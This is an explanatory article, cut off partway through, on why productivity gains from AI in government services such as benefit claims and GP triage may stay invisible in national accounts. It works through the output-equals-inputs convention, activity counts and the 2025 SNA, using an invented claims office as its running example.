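# Why gains from AI in government and services may stay invisible in productivity statistics

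## What productivity statistics measure, and why unpriced services are hard to count

Productivity is the ratio of a producer's output to its inputs. Statistics offices publish it for industries and for whole economies, and governments use the figures as a guide to how fast incomes can grow. The calculation depends on prices, and most public services have no price. People don't pay the full cost of a disability claim decision or a year at a state primary school when they receive it. Statisticians therefore value such services by what they cost to provide, or by counting activities such as operations and decisions, and both methods can miss real improvements.

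Artificial intelligence makes this old problem more important. A benefits agency might use a language model to handle claims in much less time without any change in its published productivity. That possibility matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI has saved money in government. It also matters to economists who watch the data for a takeoff (a lasting rise in economic growth, caused by AI, to rates far above those of the past century), and to those who study cost disease, the economist William Baumol's claim that sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending as other sectors advance. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) gives AI's potential to transform public services as one reason for overhauling the figures.

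### Value, volume and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of what an economy produces in a year or a quarter, minus the goods and services that producers use up in the process. It is measured in money because physical quantities of different products cannot be meaningfully added together. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter for the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for measuring GDP, gives the example of adding ten tonnes of coal to twenty tonnes of sugar. The value of a single product is its price multiplied by its quantity.

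The money value of output can rise because people get more or because they pay more for the same things. To separate the two, statisticians divide the value by a price index, called a deflator. The result, called volume or real output, measures the quantity of output with price changes removed.

If a baker sells 1,000 loaves at £2.00 in one year and 1,100 loaves at £2.10 in the next, sales rise 15.5%, from £2,000 to £2,310. The price has risen 5%, so the deflator is 1.05. Dividing £2,310 by 1.05 gives £2,200, which is the second year's output at the first year's price. That is 10% more than the first year's £2,000. In this simple case, counting the loaves gives the same 10% growth in volume.

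Labour productivity is the volume of output per hour worked or per worker. If the baker's staff worked the same hours in both years, the bakery's labour productivity rose by 10%. Total factor productivity is the volume of output per unit of all inputs combined, and it usually shows a smaller gain. If wages make up 60% of the bakery's costs, and the baker used 10% more of the flour, power and ovens that make up the other 40%, then combined inputs rose by 4% and total factor productivity rose by about 5.8% (1.10 / 1.04 ≈ 1.058). The statistician does not need to know how the baker raised output, so a gain from an AI tool that plans the baking would appear in the statistics in the same way as a gain from a better oven.

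Statisticians also use prices to add unlike products together. Suppose the baker also sells 25 cakes a year at £20 each, so that bread makes up 80% of first-year sales and cakes 20%. If the number of cakes sold then rises 20%, to 30, while the number of loaves rises 10%, the bakery's total output volume rises by 80% of 10% plus 20% of 20%, which is 12%. Prices are also used to account for quality. In the UK Statistics Authority's example, car A costs twice as much as car B, so buying an A instead of a B counts as buying twice the volume of car.

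### What goes missing without a price

Competition is the reason for trusting prices in this way. Rivals can undercut a seller who charges well above cost, and buyers bid up the price of a product they expect to benefit them greatly. In a competitive market, the price should therefore equal both the cost of production, including a normal margin, and the benefit that buyers expect. Real markets only approximate this, but closely enough for statisticians to treat a price as evidence of value.

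Non-market output is the term economists use for services supplied free or below cost, mostly by government and non-profit bodies. Statisticians therefore lack market prices to multiply by quantities, a price index to adjust for inflation, weights for adding hip replacements to consultations, and price changes that might indicate when either improves.

National accountants calculate the money value of an unpriced service by adding up the costs of providing it: wages, purchased goods and services, wear on buildings and equipment, and any taxes on production, with nothing added for profit. A service that costs £4 million to run enters GDP as £4 million. In 2022 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared practice across national statistics offices and found little variation on this point.

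Cost is an imperfect measure of value, though. The UK Statistics Authority reasons that a government with a limited budget will tend to fund the services whose benefits most exceed their cost, so a sum of costs will understate what citizens receive. That argument assumes the government chooses well, but a programme that few people need would also enter the accounts at its full cost.

The volume is harder to measure. If spending on a benefits agency rises by 5%, the agency may have given its staff a 5% pay rise, or it may have hired more people and settled more claims. No price index exists to tell these apart.

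To count a service directly, statisticians must decide what to count. The United Nations draft distinguishes four stages, using health care as its example. Inputs are the staff, drugs, electricity and buildings. Activities are what the staff do, such as an examination or a heart operation. Output is the benefit the patient gets from those activities. Outcome is the patient's eventual health, which also depends on things other than medicine, such as whether the patient gives up smoking. Statisticians want to measure output but can usually observe only the other three.

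Some services can hardly be divided into units. *Public Sector Productivity* (Watson, Hoskins and Ortega-Argilés, 2025) gives the example of policing, which makes a whole community slightly safer but isn't delivered to any one person. The ONS article gives similar examples. Firefighters who attend more fires may be producing more, or their output may be their readiness to respond. A prison that holds eleven people with the staff it needed for ten may or may not have raised its output.

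### How much of the economy this affects

Public services that are free to the user account for around 20% of GDP in the UK, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services*, a 2023 paper that argued for changes to the national accounts. The share is between 19% and 24% in the other G7 countries, except the United States, where it is about 14%. The US share is probably lower in part because most hospitals there charge for care, so the accounts count much of health care as market output.

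Non-market public services in the UK are well over twice the size of manufacturing, so errors in measuring them matter for the whole economy. If AI allowed every British public service to deliver 5% more with the same resources, and the statistics captured the whole gain, GDP would be about 1% higher. If they captured none of it, GDP and every measure of national productivity that uses it would be unchanged.

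### Where the convention came from

The economists who designed national accounts in the middle of the twentieth century disagreed about how to treat non-market services. Simon Kuznets, who built the early American estimates of national income, proposed leaving them out. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the British economist John Hicks changed his mind at least twice. They and their colleagues settled on a compromise, the output-equals-inputs convention, under which statisticians treat the volume of a non-market service as equal to the volume of the inputs used to produce it.

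The convention was practical because governments know what they spend and whom they employ, and two statisticians working from the same records will reach the same figure. But it meant that measured productivity in these services could never change. The UK used it from the early 1960s until 1998. In recent decades the UK counted staff, purchases and the wear on capital as inputs, while some other countries, including the United States, at one time counted only employment.

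By the 1990s many national accountants thought the convention of measuring public services by their inputs was untenable. Public services had grown, and finance ministries wanted to know what their money bought, which input measures could not show. The 1993 version of the SNA therefore advised countries to measure the output of public services directly. The UK was among the first to do so, and from about 1998 it measured roughly two-thirds of public service output by value this way. It continued to measure the rest, chiefly defence and other services to the public as a whole, by inputs. Watson and colleagues report that the ONS still measures a third of services by their inputs.

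International advice has kept the same direction since then. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the latest SNA in March 2025, and in June the UN Economic and Social Council issued a resolution on the new standard, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The UN draft recommends measuring output directly for services that individuals receive, above all health and education. It keeps the input method for collective services such as defence, and as a second-best choice wherever a new direct measure has not yet passed its tests.

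### The methods in use, and how economists rank them

Statistics offices now choose among four broad methods for measuring public services. The output-equals-inputs convention measures a service by the staff, supplies and capital used to provide it. A cost-weighted activity index counts activities, such as operations or decisions, and weights each kind by its unit cost, so a heart operation counts for more than a check-up. Some offices add a quality adjustment, which raises or lowers the count according to how much good each activity does. Where private firms sell a similar service, statisticians can use its market price index to deflate public spending. The 2022 ONS comparison found that activity counts are most common for education and input measures for public administration and defence, while health care is split among all the methods.

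The most widely used ranking of methods for measuring the output of unpriced services comes from the economist Erwin Diewert. *The Measurement of Nonmarket Sector Outputs and Inputs Using Cost Weights* (2008) puts buyers' own valuations first, meaning the price a household would pay for one more unit of the service. These valuations come closest to a market price, but experts seldom agree on them, and a statistics office needs figures that others can reproduce. The second-best method is to value each unit at what it costs to produce, as the cost-weighted activity index does. Setting output growth equal to input growth comes last, and Diewert's *Productivity Measurement in the Public Sector* (2017) reserves it for services on which statisticians have little or no information about quantities.

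So the better a method is in principle, the harder it is to carry out. Quality adjustment, which this ranking does not list separately, can be seen as an attempt to move from the second method toward the first, because it keeps the cost weights and adds evidence about what the service is worth to its users.

### An invented claims office

To compare the methods, imagine a government office that decides benefit claims and charges claimants nothing. It employs 100 caseworkers at £40,000 a year each, and their pay, £4 million in total, is its only cost. Each caseworker makes 1,000 decisions a year, so the office makes 100,000 at £40 each. It gets 90% of them right. In the rest, it refuses people who qualify, pays people who do not, or gets the amount wrong.

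The office then introduces an AI system that reads the documents and drafts the decisions. If we ignore the price of the software and assume that pay and working hours per person stay the same, four results are possible.

In Case 1, 80 caseworkers make the same 100,000 decisions, 90% of them correct, and the wage bill falls to £3.2 million. In Case 2, the office keeps all 100 caseworkers, who now make 125,000 decisions with the same share correct, perhaps by clearing a backlog. In Case 3, the numbers of staff and decisions stay the same, but the system catches mistakes, so 99% of decisions are correct. In Case 4, decisions take a fifth less time, as in Case 1, but all the caseworkers stay and spend the saved hours on work that the office does not record, such as helping confused claimants over the telephone to find the right papers.

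| | Caseworkers | Wage bill | Decisions | Correct decisions | Correct decisions per caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | £4.0m | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 |
| Case 1 | 80 | £3.2m | 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,125 |
| Case 2 | 100 | £4.0m | 125,000 | 112,500 | 1,125 |
| Case 3 | 100 | £4.0m | 100,000 | 99,000 | 990 |
| Case 4 | 100 | £4.0m | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900, plus the unrecorded help |

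The last column is a rough measure of what the AI system has achieved. It shows the office doing 25% better in Cases 1 and 2 and 10% better in Case 3. It counts every wrong decision as worth nothing, which undervalues a payment that is only a few pounds out and ignores the harm of a refusal that causes someone to lose their home. It shows no gain in Case 4, although the claimants who got through on the telephone benefited.

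## Output counted as cost: how the convention hides an AI gain

Under the output-equals-inputs convention, statisticians measure the volume of a public service's output by adding up its costs after removing price changes from each one separately. These costs include depreciation, the yearly wear on buildings and equipment. For example, statisticians divide the wage bill by an index of public sector pay and the electricity bill by an index of electricity prices. Where they have no suitable price index, they may use a quantity directly, such as hours worked.

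The invented claims office has only one input, labour. Suppose its wage bill rises 5%, from £4.0 million to £4.2 million, before any AI arrives. If the cause is a 5% pay rise, the pay index is 1.05, and £4.2 million divided by 1.05 is £4.0 million, so measured output has not changed. If the office instead hires five more caseworkers at the old rate of pay, the index stays at 1.00 and measured output rises 5%, even if the new caseworkers have no claims to decide.

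The convention concerns only the volume of output. Every method starts from the same money value, £4 million, but the methods differ in how that value changes from year to year after price changes are removed. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of draft chapters of the new SNA, says that valuing output by its inputs does not make output and inputs the same thing, and that productivity can change in non-market services as it can anywhere else.

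### Why measured productivity cannot change

In year 1, a service that uses inputs in quantities x₁ at prices w₁ costs Σw₁x₁, summed over all inputs. The volume of those inputs is their cost at year 0 prices w₀, which is Σw₀x₁. The convention uses the same figure as the volume of output. Total factor productivity, the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs, is therefore Σw₀x₁ / Σw₀x₁ = 1 every year, so its measured growth is zero whatever the staff achieve.

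The implied price of the service is its cost divided by its volume, Σw₁x₁ / Σw₀x₁, which is an index of input prices. In the claims office, the implied price of a decision therefore moves exactly with caseworkers' pay. If pay rises 5%, the accounts will show a 5% rise in the price of benefit administration, even if AI has cut the cost of each decision by a fifth. In a market industry, output prices can change by a different amount from input prices. If a baker's input prices rise 5% but the same inputs produce 3% more bread, the baker can keep the same margin by raising prices only about 2%. Statisticians can calculate the 3% productivity gain from the difference between the two price changes.

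Labour productivity can still rise under the convention if each worker uses more equipment or purchased services, because these add to measured output without adding workers. But the rise depends only on how much the office spent on them, so unused software would raise measured productivity as much as useful software that cost the same.

### The four cases

In Case 1 the office makes the same 100,000 decisions with 80 caseworkers. Pay per person has not changed, so the volume of labour falls from £4.0 million to £3.2 million, and measured output therefore falls 20%. An office that dismissed a fifth of its staff and left 20,000 claimants without a decision would have the same entry in the accounts.

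The gain is also missing from GDP. Suppose the 20 caseworkers who leave find other jobs and add £0.8 million a year to their new employers' output. Statisticians subtract £0.8 million from the claims office's output and add £0.8 million elsewhere, so GDP does not change, even though the country has all the old decisions and £0.8 million of new output. If a private insurer had done the same thing, statisticians using an accurate price index would have recorded no change in the insurer's output, and GDP would have risen by £0.8 million.

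In Cases 2, 3 and 4 the office keeps its 100 caseworkers at the same pay, and measured output stays at £4.0 million. Clearing a backlog of 25,000 claims doesn't change that figure, nor does raising the share of correct decisions from 90% to 99%. In Case 4 the hours staff spend on the telephone count as output, at the same value per hour as the hours they used to spend reading documents.

### The cost of the AI itself

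Now suppose the office pays a software firm £0.2 million a year to license the AI system. The accounts treat the licence as a service used up during the year. Since output is measured as the sum of costs, the office's gross output rises by £0.2 million. Value added, the part of output that the office itself contributes, is gross output minus purchases, so the licence doesn't change it.

| | Change in correct decisions per caseworker | Measured output without licence | Gross output with licence | Value added with licence |
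|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | £4.0m | – | – |
| Case 1 | +25% | £3.2m | £3.4m | £3.2m |
| Case 2 | +25% | £4.0m | £4.2m | £4.0m |
| Case 3 | +10% | £4.0m | £4.2m | £4.0m |
| Case 4 | 0%, plus the unrecorded help | £4.0m | £4.2m | £4.0m |

In Cases 2 to 4 the licence thus raises the office's gross output by 5%. A system that produced useless drafts at the same price would raise it just as much.

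The effect on GDP depends on who supplies the tool. If a domestic firm makes it with domestic staff and equipment that would otherwise have been idle, the firm's value added rises by £0.2 million and so does GDP. If the office imports it, government spending and imports both rise by £0.2 million and cancel out in GDP. Many real purchases would fall in between, such as when a local firm resells access to a foreign company's model.

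If the office's budget is fixed at £4.0 million, it can pay for the £0.2 million licence by employing five fewer caseworkers. Gross output then stays at £4.0 million, but the office's value added falls 5%, to £3.8 million. So a government that moves spending from staff to AI suppliers will tend to shrink its own measured contribution to GDP, even if the service improves.

Value added also depends on whether the office rents or buys the system. If the office buys it outright for £1.0 million and uses it for five years, national accountants would treat the purchase as an investment. Spreading its cost evenly would add £0.2 million of depreciation to the office's costs each year. Depreciation is part of gross value added, so value added would rise by 5%, to £4.2 million. Renting the same tool at the same yearly cost would leave value added unchanged.

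### Can better technology make measured productivity fall?

Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that the convention can turn an improvement into a measured decline. They start from the standard model of production, Y = A × f(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and f gives the most that a producer can make from that capital and labour with current technology. Total factor productivity, A, is therefore Y / f(K, L). Public services have no price with which to value Y, so Kuosmanen and Zhou replace Y with its cost, rK + wL, where r and w are the real prices of capital and labour. Measured productivity becomes (rK + wL) / f(K, L).

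In their proof for technical progress, a better technology raises f, so the same staff and equipment can produce more, while K, L, r and w do not change. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, so measured productivity falls. Their examples include a clinic that adopts a free AI chatbot to sort patients' inquiries, and teachers who use free generative AI to write feedback on pupils' work. They derive a similar fall when a service finds a cheaper mix of inputs, when it moves closer to its most efficient size, and when its inputs become cheaper. They suggest that a drop in productivity measured this way could be a sign of improvement.

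In the claims office, f is the number of decisions that the caseworkers are able to make, so this fraction is the cost of a decision. It falls by 20%, from £40 before AI (£4.0 million / 100,000) to £32 in Case 2 (£4.0 million / 125,000). Unit cost ought to fall when technology improves, and the result looks paradoxical only because the formula defines unit cost as productivity.

To work out the £32, a statistician also has to know that the staff can now make 125,000 decisions, which is already a measure of output and makes the convention unnecessary. Growth accounting, the usual way of calculating total factor productivity for an industry, weights the growth of each input by its share of total cost and subtracts the sum from the growth of output. It does not use f directly. Productivity growth is zero in both cases, because inputs and output both fall by 20% in Case 1 and neither changes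 in Case 2.

Estimating f from the data would not restore the decline. In data built on the convention, every office produces £40,000 of output per caseworker with or without AI. Fitting a production function to those figures would give the same straight line every year, so the improvement would never enter the denominator. The decline could appear if a researcher took f from elsewhere, such as private firms that count the claims they settle, and applied it to the public office, but ordinary growth accounting does not include this step.

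The result about cheaper inputs also depends on a choice of deflator that statisticians can avoid. When public pay falls by 3% relative to general inflation, an analyst who deflates the wage bill by general inflation will see an apparent 3% drop in the volume of output. If the analyst uses a pay index, as the convention requires, the price of the service falls by 3% relative to general inflation and the volume stays the same. People do make the mistake of adjusting a department's budget for consumer price inflation and calling the result real output.

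Kuosmanen and Zhou illustrate their argument with 1995–2020 data for the UK and Finland from EUKLEMS & INTANProd, an international database of productivity by industry. In both countries, measured total factor productivity fell substantially in education and in health and social work. Kuosmanen and Zhou acknowledge that this conflicts with Diewert's result that productivity should stay constant under the convention, and take the decline as evidence that the published figures can seriously mislead.

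The series are weak evidence for the paradox. Applied consistently, the convention produces flat productivity, so something else must have caused the decline. The convention can't be the main influence in the UK, because the ONS counted activities in education and health care for most of the period. The UK Statistics Authority lists both services as having activity-based output in its productivity series even before its recent review. Staff numbers may have grown faster than the count of pupils and patients, or the people who built the database may have measured inputs differently from the national accountants. If they gave extra weight to better-qualified staff, for example, their inputs would grow faster than the inputs already included in the output figure, and the difference would appear as falling productivity. Both industries also contain private schools, clinics and care homes, whose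 services have a price. Kuosmanen and Zhou do not separate these explanations.

Kuosmanen and Zhou's worry about incentives is more convincing. They fear that public bodies could inflate measured productivity by raising pay. A proper pay index would prevent this, but a body could still raise its measured output by hiring, so a manager judged on output by ministers would have a reason not to let AI replace anyone. Kuosmanen and Zhou also criticise cost-weighted activity indexes, and want statisticians to value public services by what people would be willing to pay for them.

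### Who uses the convention now

The United States measures the output of almost all of its general government by cost. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, explains the method in *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019), a chapter of its handbook. BEA adds up employees' pay, depreciation, and purchased goods and services. To get volumes, it adjusts most purchases for price changes and moves labour in line with employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and, for the armed forces, the Department of Defense. BEA says that estimates made this way assume no change in productivity.

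The chapter gives amounts for 2012, when the output of general government was $2,994 billion and pay accounted for $1,556 billion of it, or 52%. So if every federal, state and local office had used AI to do the same work with 10% fewer people at every grade, measured government output would have fallen by about 5%.

BEA would prefer to measure services directly where it can, for example by counting students taught, patients treated or fires put out. It has researched such measures for education and other areas, but in 2019 it still described the work as preliminary and noted that critics had found fault with the British counts. The National Academies' *Measuring the Government Sector of the U.S. Economic Accounts* (1998) had already called the assumption of unchanging productivity arbitrary.

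The assumption does not apply to what BEA calls government enterprises. These are public bodies that cover much or all of their costs by selling services, such as the Postal Service, the Tennessee Valley Authority and city transit systems, and BEA places them in the business sector. They have revenue and prices, so if an AI system sorted the mail with fewer workers, the gain could appear in the Postal Service's figures, whereas the same saving at the Social Security Administration would appear as a fall in output.

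The convention covers less in the UK, and its coverage is shrinking. After the 2025 review, the UK Statistics Authority still listed defence, and policing and immigration, as services whose output is assumed to equal their inputs, so their productivity growth is zero by definition. It planned new measures of policing for 2026, beginning with criminal investigation. For defence it was waiting on the Ministry of Defence, which has developed a measure of military readiness. Environmental services and many local government services remained in the group "Other", for which the ONS had no activity counts. In some years this group has the highest spending after health care and education.

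The change closest to the claims office came in social security administration, the service that decides benefit claims. Until the review, the ONS measured the service's output by its inputs, so a British benefits agency with an AI system as good as the one in Case 2 would have had zero productivity growth in the official series. In spring 2025 the ONS moved this service and tax administration to activity counts, and it labels the new figures as statistics under development. These changes went first into public service productivity, which the ONS publishes separately from GDP. The ONS intends to bring the same measures into the national accounts later, so for a time a gain in benefit administration could appear in one official series but not the other.

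### What the 2025 SNA changes

The new SNA still values unpriced services at cost, but it counts more costs. Under the 2008 edition, the cost of a public building or computer was only its depreciation. The new edition adds a return on the money tied up in the asset, which a private owner would expect but the old rule set at zero for government. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Consistency in the application of the sum of costs approach*, the return also applies to assets such as significant inventories and land in use, but not to city parks, historical monuments or undeveloped land, because the data on them are too poor.

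The return equals the value of the assets multiplied by a rate, and there is no agreed way to choose the rate. BEA has listed the private sector rate of return and the interest rate on municipal bonds among the options. Australia's government advises using 7% above inflation to appraise its projects. *Guidelines for estimating the net return to capital for non-market production*, a consultation paper from the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, the group of international bodies that oversees the SNA, proposed 2% above inflation for general government, on the grounds that governments can borrow long-term at about that rate. A country with an inflation target of 2% would therefore use 4%. To measure volumes, statisticians would hold the rate and the asset prices at base-year levels.

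In the working group's example, a government service costs 25 in pay, 15 in materials and 12 in depreciation, and the return on its assets is 13. Its output is 52 under the old rule and 65 under the new one, which adds the return. Output therefore rises 25%, though people receive the same service. Government borrowing stays the same because the accounts record the extra output as extra government consumption. Few real services will have a return so large relative to their other costs, but GDP will rise in every country that adopts the rule, and the UN Statistics Division has said the effect may be significant.

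The new rule still doesn't make productivity gains visible. It counts the return as one more input, and the convention adds the same amount to measured output, so the ratio of output to inputs stays at 1. In the claims office that bought its system for £1.0 million, the new rule would add 4% of that price, or £40,000, to output in the first year, on top of the £0.2 million of depreciation. It would add £40,000 whether the system caught every mistake or sat unused. A government that spent heavily on AI hardware would see its measured output grow faster under the new rule than under the old, with no evidence that its services had improved.

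The draft chapters published by the UK Statistics Authority also keep the convention, but say that an office using it should count all inputs, not only labour, and tell readers which method it has used. They acknowledge that deflating costs takes no account of productivity changes or the quality of the service.

Countries will not all make the change at the same time, and some may not make it in full. The UK has chosen the new SNA as its default standard. But the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics* (2026), the papers for a January meeting of expert advisers, still marked the return on public assets "potential to deviate". The ONS first wanted to know more about how the return would affect GDP and comparisons with other countries.

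### Spotting the convention in a methods note

To tell whether a statistical office uses the convention, look in its methods note for the passage on volumes, which may be called "real" or "constant price" estimates. If the passage describes deflating pay and purchases and mentions no count of services, the office is using the convention. Other signs are the terms "input method" and "inputs = outputs", a statement that volume follows employment or hours worked, and the description of a service as "collective". A mention of cost is not enough, because nearly every office uses cost for the money value of government output.

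Some notes describe a variant that is harder to recognise. The SNA allows statisticians to construct a "pseudo output price index" by lowering the index of input prices by the productivity growth of a related activity. If private insurers had become 3% more productive at handling claims, the statistician could assume that the public claims office had as well. The office's published productivity would then grow 3% whether or not it had an AI system, because the figure would contain no information about the office. According to the SNA, data for such an adjustment are rarely available for government.

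When the methods note is vague, the published figures can still show whether output was counted as cost. A productivity index that stays at exactly 100 for years almost certainly comes from this convention. Dividing spending at current prices by the published volume of output gives the implied price of the service. If that price follows an index of public pay and purchase costs year after year, measured output is following inputs.

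Productivity totals often combine services that a statistical office measures in different ways. If the office measures a third of public services by their inputs, as the ONS has done, and AI makes every service 10% more productive, measured total productivity would rise by only about 6.7%, even if the office measured the other two-thirds perfectly.

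## Output counted as activities: which AI gains appear and which vanish

The ONS uses a cost-weighted activity index for most of the public services it measures. Each year it counts the activities of each kind, such as new claims decided and old claims reviewed, and multiplies each count by that activity's unit cost in an earlier year, the base year.

Let c₀ be the unit cost of an activity in the base year, and let q₀ and q₁ be the number of units in the base year and the current year. The index, summed over all activities, is

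Σc₀q₁ / Σc₀q₀

The output index divides what this year's activities would have cost at base-year unit costs by what the base year's activities did cost. Under the European System of Accounts (ESA 2010), the European Union's legally binding version of the national accounts standard, the base year is always the previous year, and statisticians link the annual growth rates into a longer series. ESA 2010 justifies using unit costs as weights by treating them as equivalent to prices, since they are what society has to spend to use the service.

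### The claims office under an activity count

The invented claims office has one activity, a decision, with a base-year unit cost of £40. In Case 1 it still makes 100,000 decisions, so the volume of output stays at £4.0 million. The volume of labour falls to £3.2 million, and productivity rises by 25% (1.00 / 0.80). In Case 2 the same staff make 125,000 decisions, so output rises to £5.0 million (125,000 × £40) and productivity again rises by 25%. In Cases 3 and 4 the office makes the same number of decisions with the same number of staff as before, so measured productivity doesn't change.

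| | Output | Labour | Productivity | Productivity if the AI licence costs £0.2m a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: fewer staff | 0% | −20% | +25% | +18% |
| Case 2: more decisions | +25% | 0% | +25% | +19% |
| Case 3: fewer mistakes | 0% | 0% | 0% | −5% |
| Case 4: unrecorded help | 0% | 0% | 0% | −5% |

The last column compares output with all inputs, including the software. Cases 3 and 4 become losses here because the AI licence adds to inputs but the benefits do not add to output. A government could therefore buy a system that corrects nine in ten mistakes and see its published productivity fall by 5%.

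Case 1 left GDP unchanged under the output-equals-inputs convention. When output is counted as activities, the office's output doesn't fall, so GDP rises by the £0.8 million that the 20 departing caseworkers produce in their new jobs. The implied price of a decision falls by 20%, from £40 to £32, as it would in a private firm that passed on its savings.

The office could make the gain in Case 4 visible by logging its telephone calls. If nobody had helped claimants by telephone before, and the statisticians valued the saved hours at their cost, the calls would add £0.8 million to output and productivity would rise by 20%. But if staff had always done so, and the office began logging the calls only when it installed the AI system, part of that rise would come from the new log.

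### Does the index merely equal total cost?

Kuosmanen and Zhou argue that counting activities does not fix the problems with measuring output by inputs, because a cost-weighted sum of activities equals total cost. In their proof, each activity accounts for a share α of the service's total cost C, so its unit cost is c = αC / q, where q is the number of units. Multiplying the unit cost by q to get the activity's value cancels q and gives αC again. The shares add up to one, so the values of all the activities add up to C.

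The algebra is correct for any single year, but measuring growth means comparing two years, and the result depends on which year's unit costs are applied to each year's quantities. Suppose a statistician multiplies each year's decisions by that year's unit cost. In Case 2, this gives 100,000 × £40 before the AI system and 125,000 × £32 after it. Both come to £4.0 million, so the gain does not appear in measured output, as Kuosmanen and Zhou predict. In Case 1, output after the AI system is 100,000 × £32, or £3.2 million, so it appears to fall by 20%.

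The published index uses the same unit costs for both years. At £40 a decision, output in Case 2 rises from £4.0 million to £5.0 million, or 25%. At the new cost of £32, it would rise from £3.2 million to £4.0 million, which is also 25%. Updating the weights every year, as ESA 2010 requires, does not distort measured growth as long as each comparison uses the same weights for both years.

The proposition does apply to some comparisons within one year. If an analyst compares the AI-equipped office of Case 2 with a neighbour that still spends £40 on a decision, and values each office's decisions at its own unit cost, both offices will appear to produce £40,000 of output per caseworker. Valuing every office's decisions at the national average cost avoids this.

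When AI makes one activity much cheaper than the others, measured output growth depends on which year's unit costs are used as weights. Suppose half of the office's 100,000 decisions are renewals costing £20 and half are full assessments costing £60. An AI system halves the cost of a renewal, and the office makes 100,000 renewals for the money that used to pay for 50,000. Its output has grown by 25% at the old unit costs and by 14% at the new ones. ONS statisticians give a similar example of a hospital during the pandemic, whose output falls by 17.9% at the previous year's unit costs and by 10.0% at the current year's, and they consider neither figure wrong. National accounts normally use the older weights, but the base year then moves forward, so a renewal counts for only £10 in the following year. An activity that AI makes steadily cheaper therefore contributes less and less to measured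 growth.

### When AI replaces one activity with another

Imagine a doctors' surgery that provides 10,000 appointments a year at £40 each. It introduces an AI triage service that questions patients online and tells them what to do. The service resolves 2,000 of the inquiries at £5 each, and we assume it helps every one of those patients as well as a doctor would have. The surgery now provides 8,000 appointments and 2,000 online contacts. Valued at unit cost, its measured output falls by 17.5%, from £400,000 to £330,000.

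Measured productivity depends on what the surgery does with the doctors' freed time. If it cuts its spending by £70,000, inputs and output both fall by 17.5% and productivity doesn't change, although the same patients have had the same help for less money. If the doctors fill the free slots with 2,000 other patients, output and inputs both rise by 2.5% and productivity again stays the same, although the surgery has helped a fifth more people. If the slots stay empty, measured productivity falls by almost 20%. The online contact did not exist in the base year, so it had no unit cost then. If the statisticians leave it out until they have one, output in the first case falls by 20% instead of 17.5%.

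The same problem arose with day surgery in English hospitals. A hospital that moves simple knee replacements from overnight stays to day surgery does the same operations for less money, but the index used to give day cases a lower weight, so the move counted as a loss of output. In spring 2025 the ONS began giving a procedure the same weight in either setting. It extended this to outpatient procedures only where the health service pays the same price for them. If the statisticians did the same for the imaginary surgery, its output would stay level while its inputs fell by 17.5%, and productivity would rise by 21%.

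The closest parallel to AI triage is the ambulance service. Crews and clinicians increasingly treat people at the scene or advise them by phone, which costs less than driving them to hospital. The ONS now weights all three by one average unit cost, so a shift towards phone advice no longer lowers measured output. It kept separate weights for emergency calls and for cases from NHS 111, the non-emergency phone line, because these do not necessarily replace an ambulance journey.

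Giving a cheap service the same weight as an expensive one assumes that both do equal good. If an AI system missed serious illnesses, the statistics would then show a gain where there was a loss. The UK Statistics Authority has little data to judge even "virtual wards", where patients receive hospital care at home. A new AI service will therefore probably carry a low weight until someone has studied its patients' outcomes.

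Merging activities can distort the figures even more. From 2013 Universal Credit, a single benefit, began to replace six older ones, so a claimant with several case files ended up with one. The Authority calculates that if the ONS had gone on counting files of equal cost, the reform could have appeared to cut productivity by up to 86%. The ONS abandoned its count in 2018 and went back to measuring the service by its inputs. An AI agent that filled in one application for everything a household could claim would distort the figures in the same way. If each claimant at the invented office used to need four decisions and now needs one, the count falls from 100,000 to 25,000 and measured output falls by 75%.

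For Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced, the ONS now weights claims by average payment instead of average cost. One claim that pays as much as four old ones counts as the same output, so any saving in staff appears as higher productivity. The ONS also adjusts for growth in the number of entitlements per claim and for the yearly rise in payments with inflation. But a claim that pays twice as much counts as twice the output even when it takes no more work to decide.

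According to the Authority, activity counts record gains in carrying out an existing process, such as deciding a claim faster, but measure gains poorly when a service changes to a different process. The claims office in Cases 1 and 2 is an example of the first, and the surgery's triage service is an example of the second.

### When AI removes the need for the service

A fire service that persuades people to fit smoke alarms will have fewer fires to put out. If statisticians measure its output by counting those fires, successful prevention lowers its measured output. The claims office could have the same problem. Suppose 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions are on second attempts by people it wrongly refused the first time. If the AI system in Case 3 prevented 4,500 of those refusals, the office would make 95,500 decisions, and its measured productivity would fall by 4.5%.

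Counting preventive work helps only a little, because prevention is cheap and so carries a low weight. The UK Statistics Authority proposes valuing prevention by the cost it avoids, defined as the fall in the chance that someone will need a later service, multiplied by the cost of that service. For example, if a £100 course that helps smokers quit cut the chance of a £20,000 operation by two percentage points, the course would count as £400.

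The proposal came from work the Authority commissioned from the economist Martin Weale, who used diabetes programmes as his example. It needs sound evidence that the prevention causes the fall, and a list of preventive services agreed in advance, so that nobody can pick a method because it makes a favoured programme look better. The ONS added cancer screening and some other preventive work to its health care count in 2024 and 2025, but counted this work at its ordinary cost. At the time of the review, the ONS had not been able to apply the new weights.

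In a 2017 paper on the internet and economic growth, the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura used the term "output-saving" technical change for improvements that let people get the same benefit from less output. For example, a parent who learns from a reliable AI service that a child's rash will clear up without treatment gets what an appointment would have provided, and the health service provides one appointment fewer. Ordinary technical change raises measured productivity because producers make the same output from fewer inputs. When the change is output-saving, measured productivity may not rise, because output falls along with inputs or falls alone.

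### When AI multiplies things that are easy to count

Activity counts can also rise without any benefit to the public. The ONS counts hospital work in "finished consultant episodes", so a patient who changes consultants during a stay adds an extra episode. Researchers at the University of York avoid this by counting each stay once. Until 2025, changes in excess bed days, the extra days of unusually long stays, also affected the ONS measure of hospital output.

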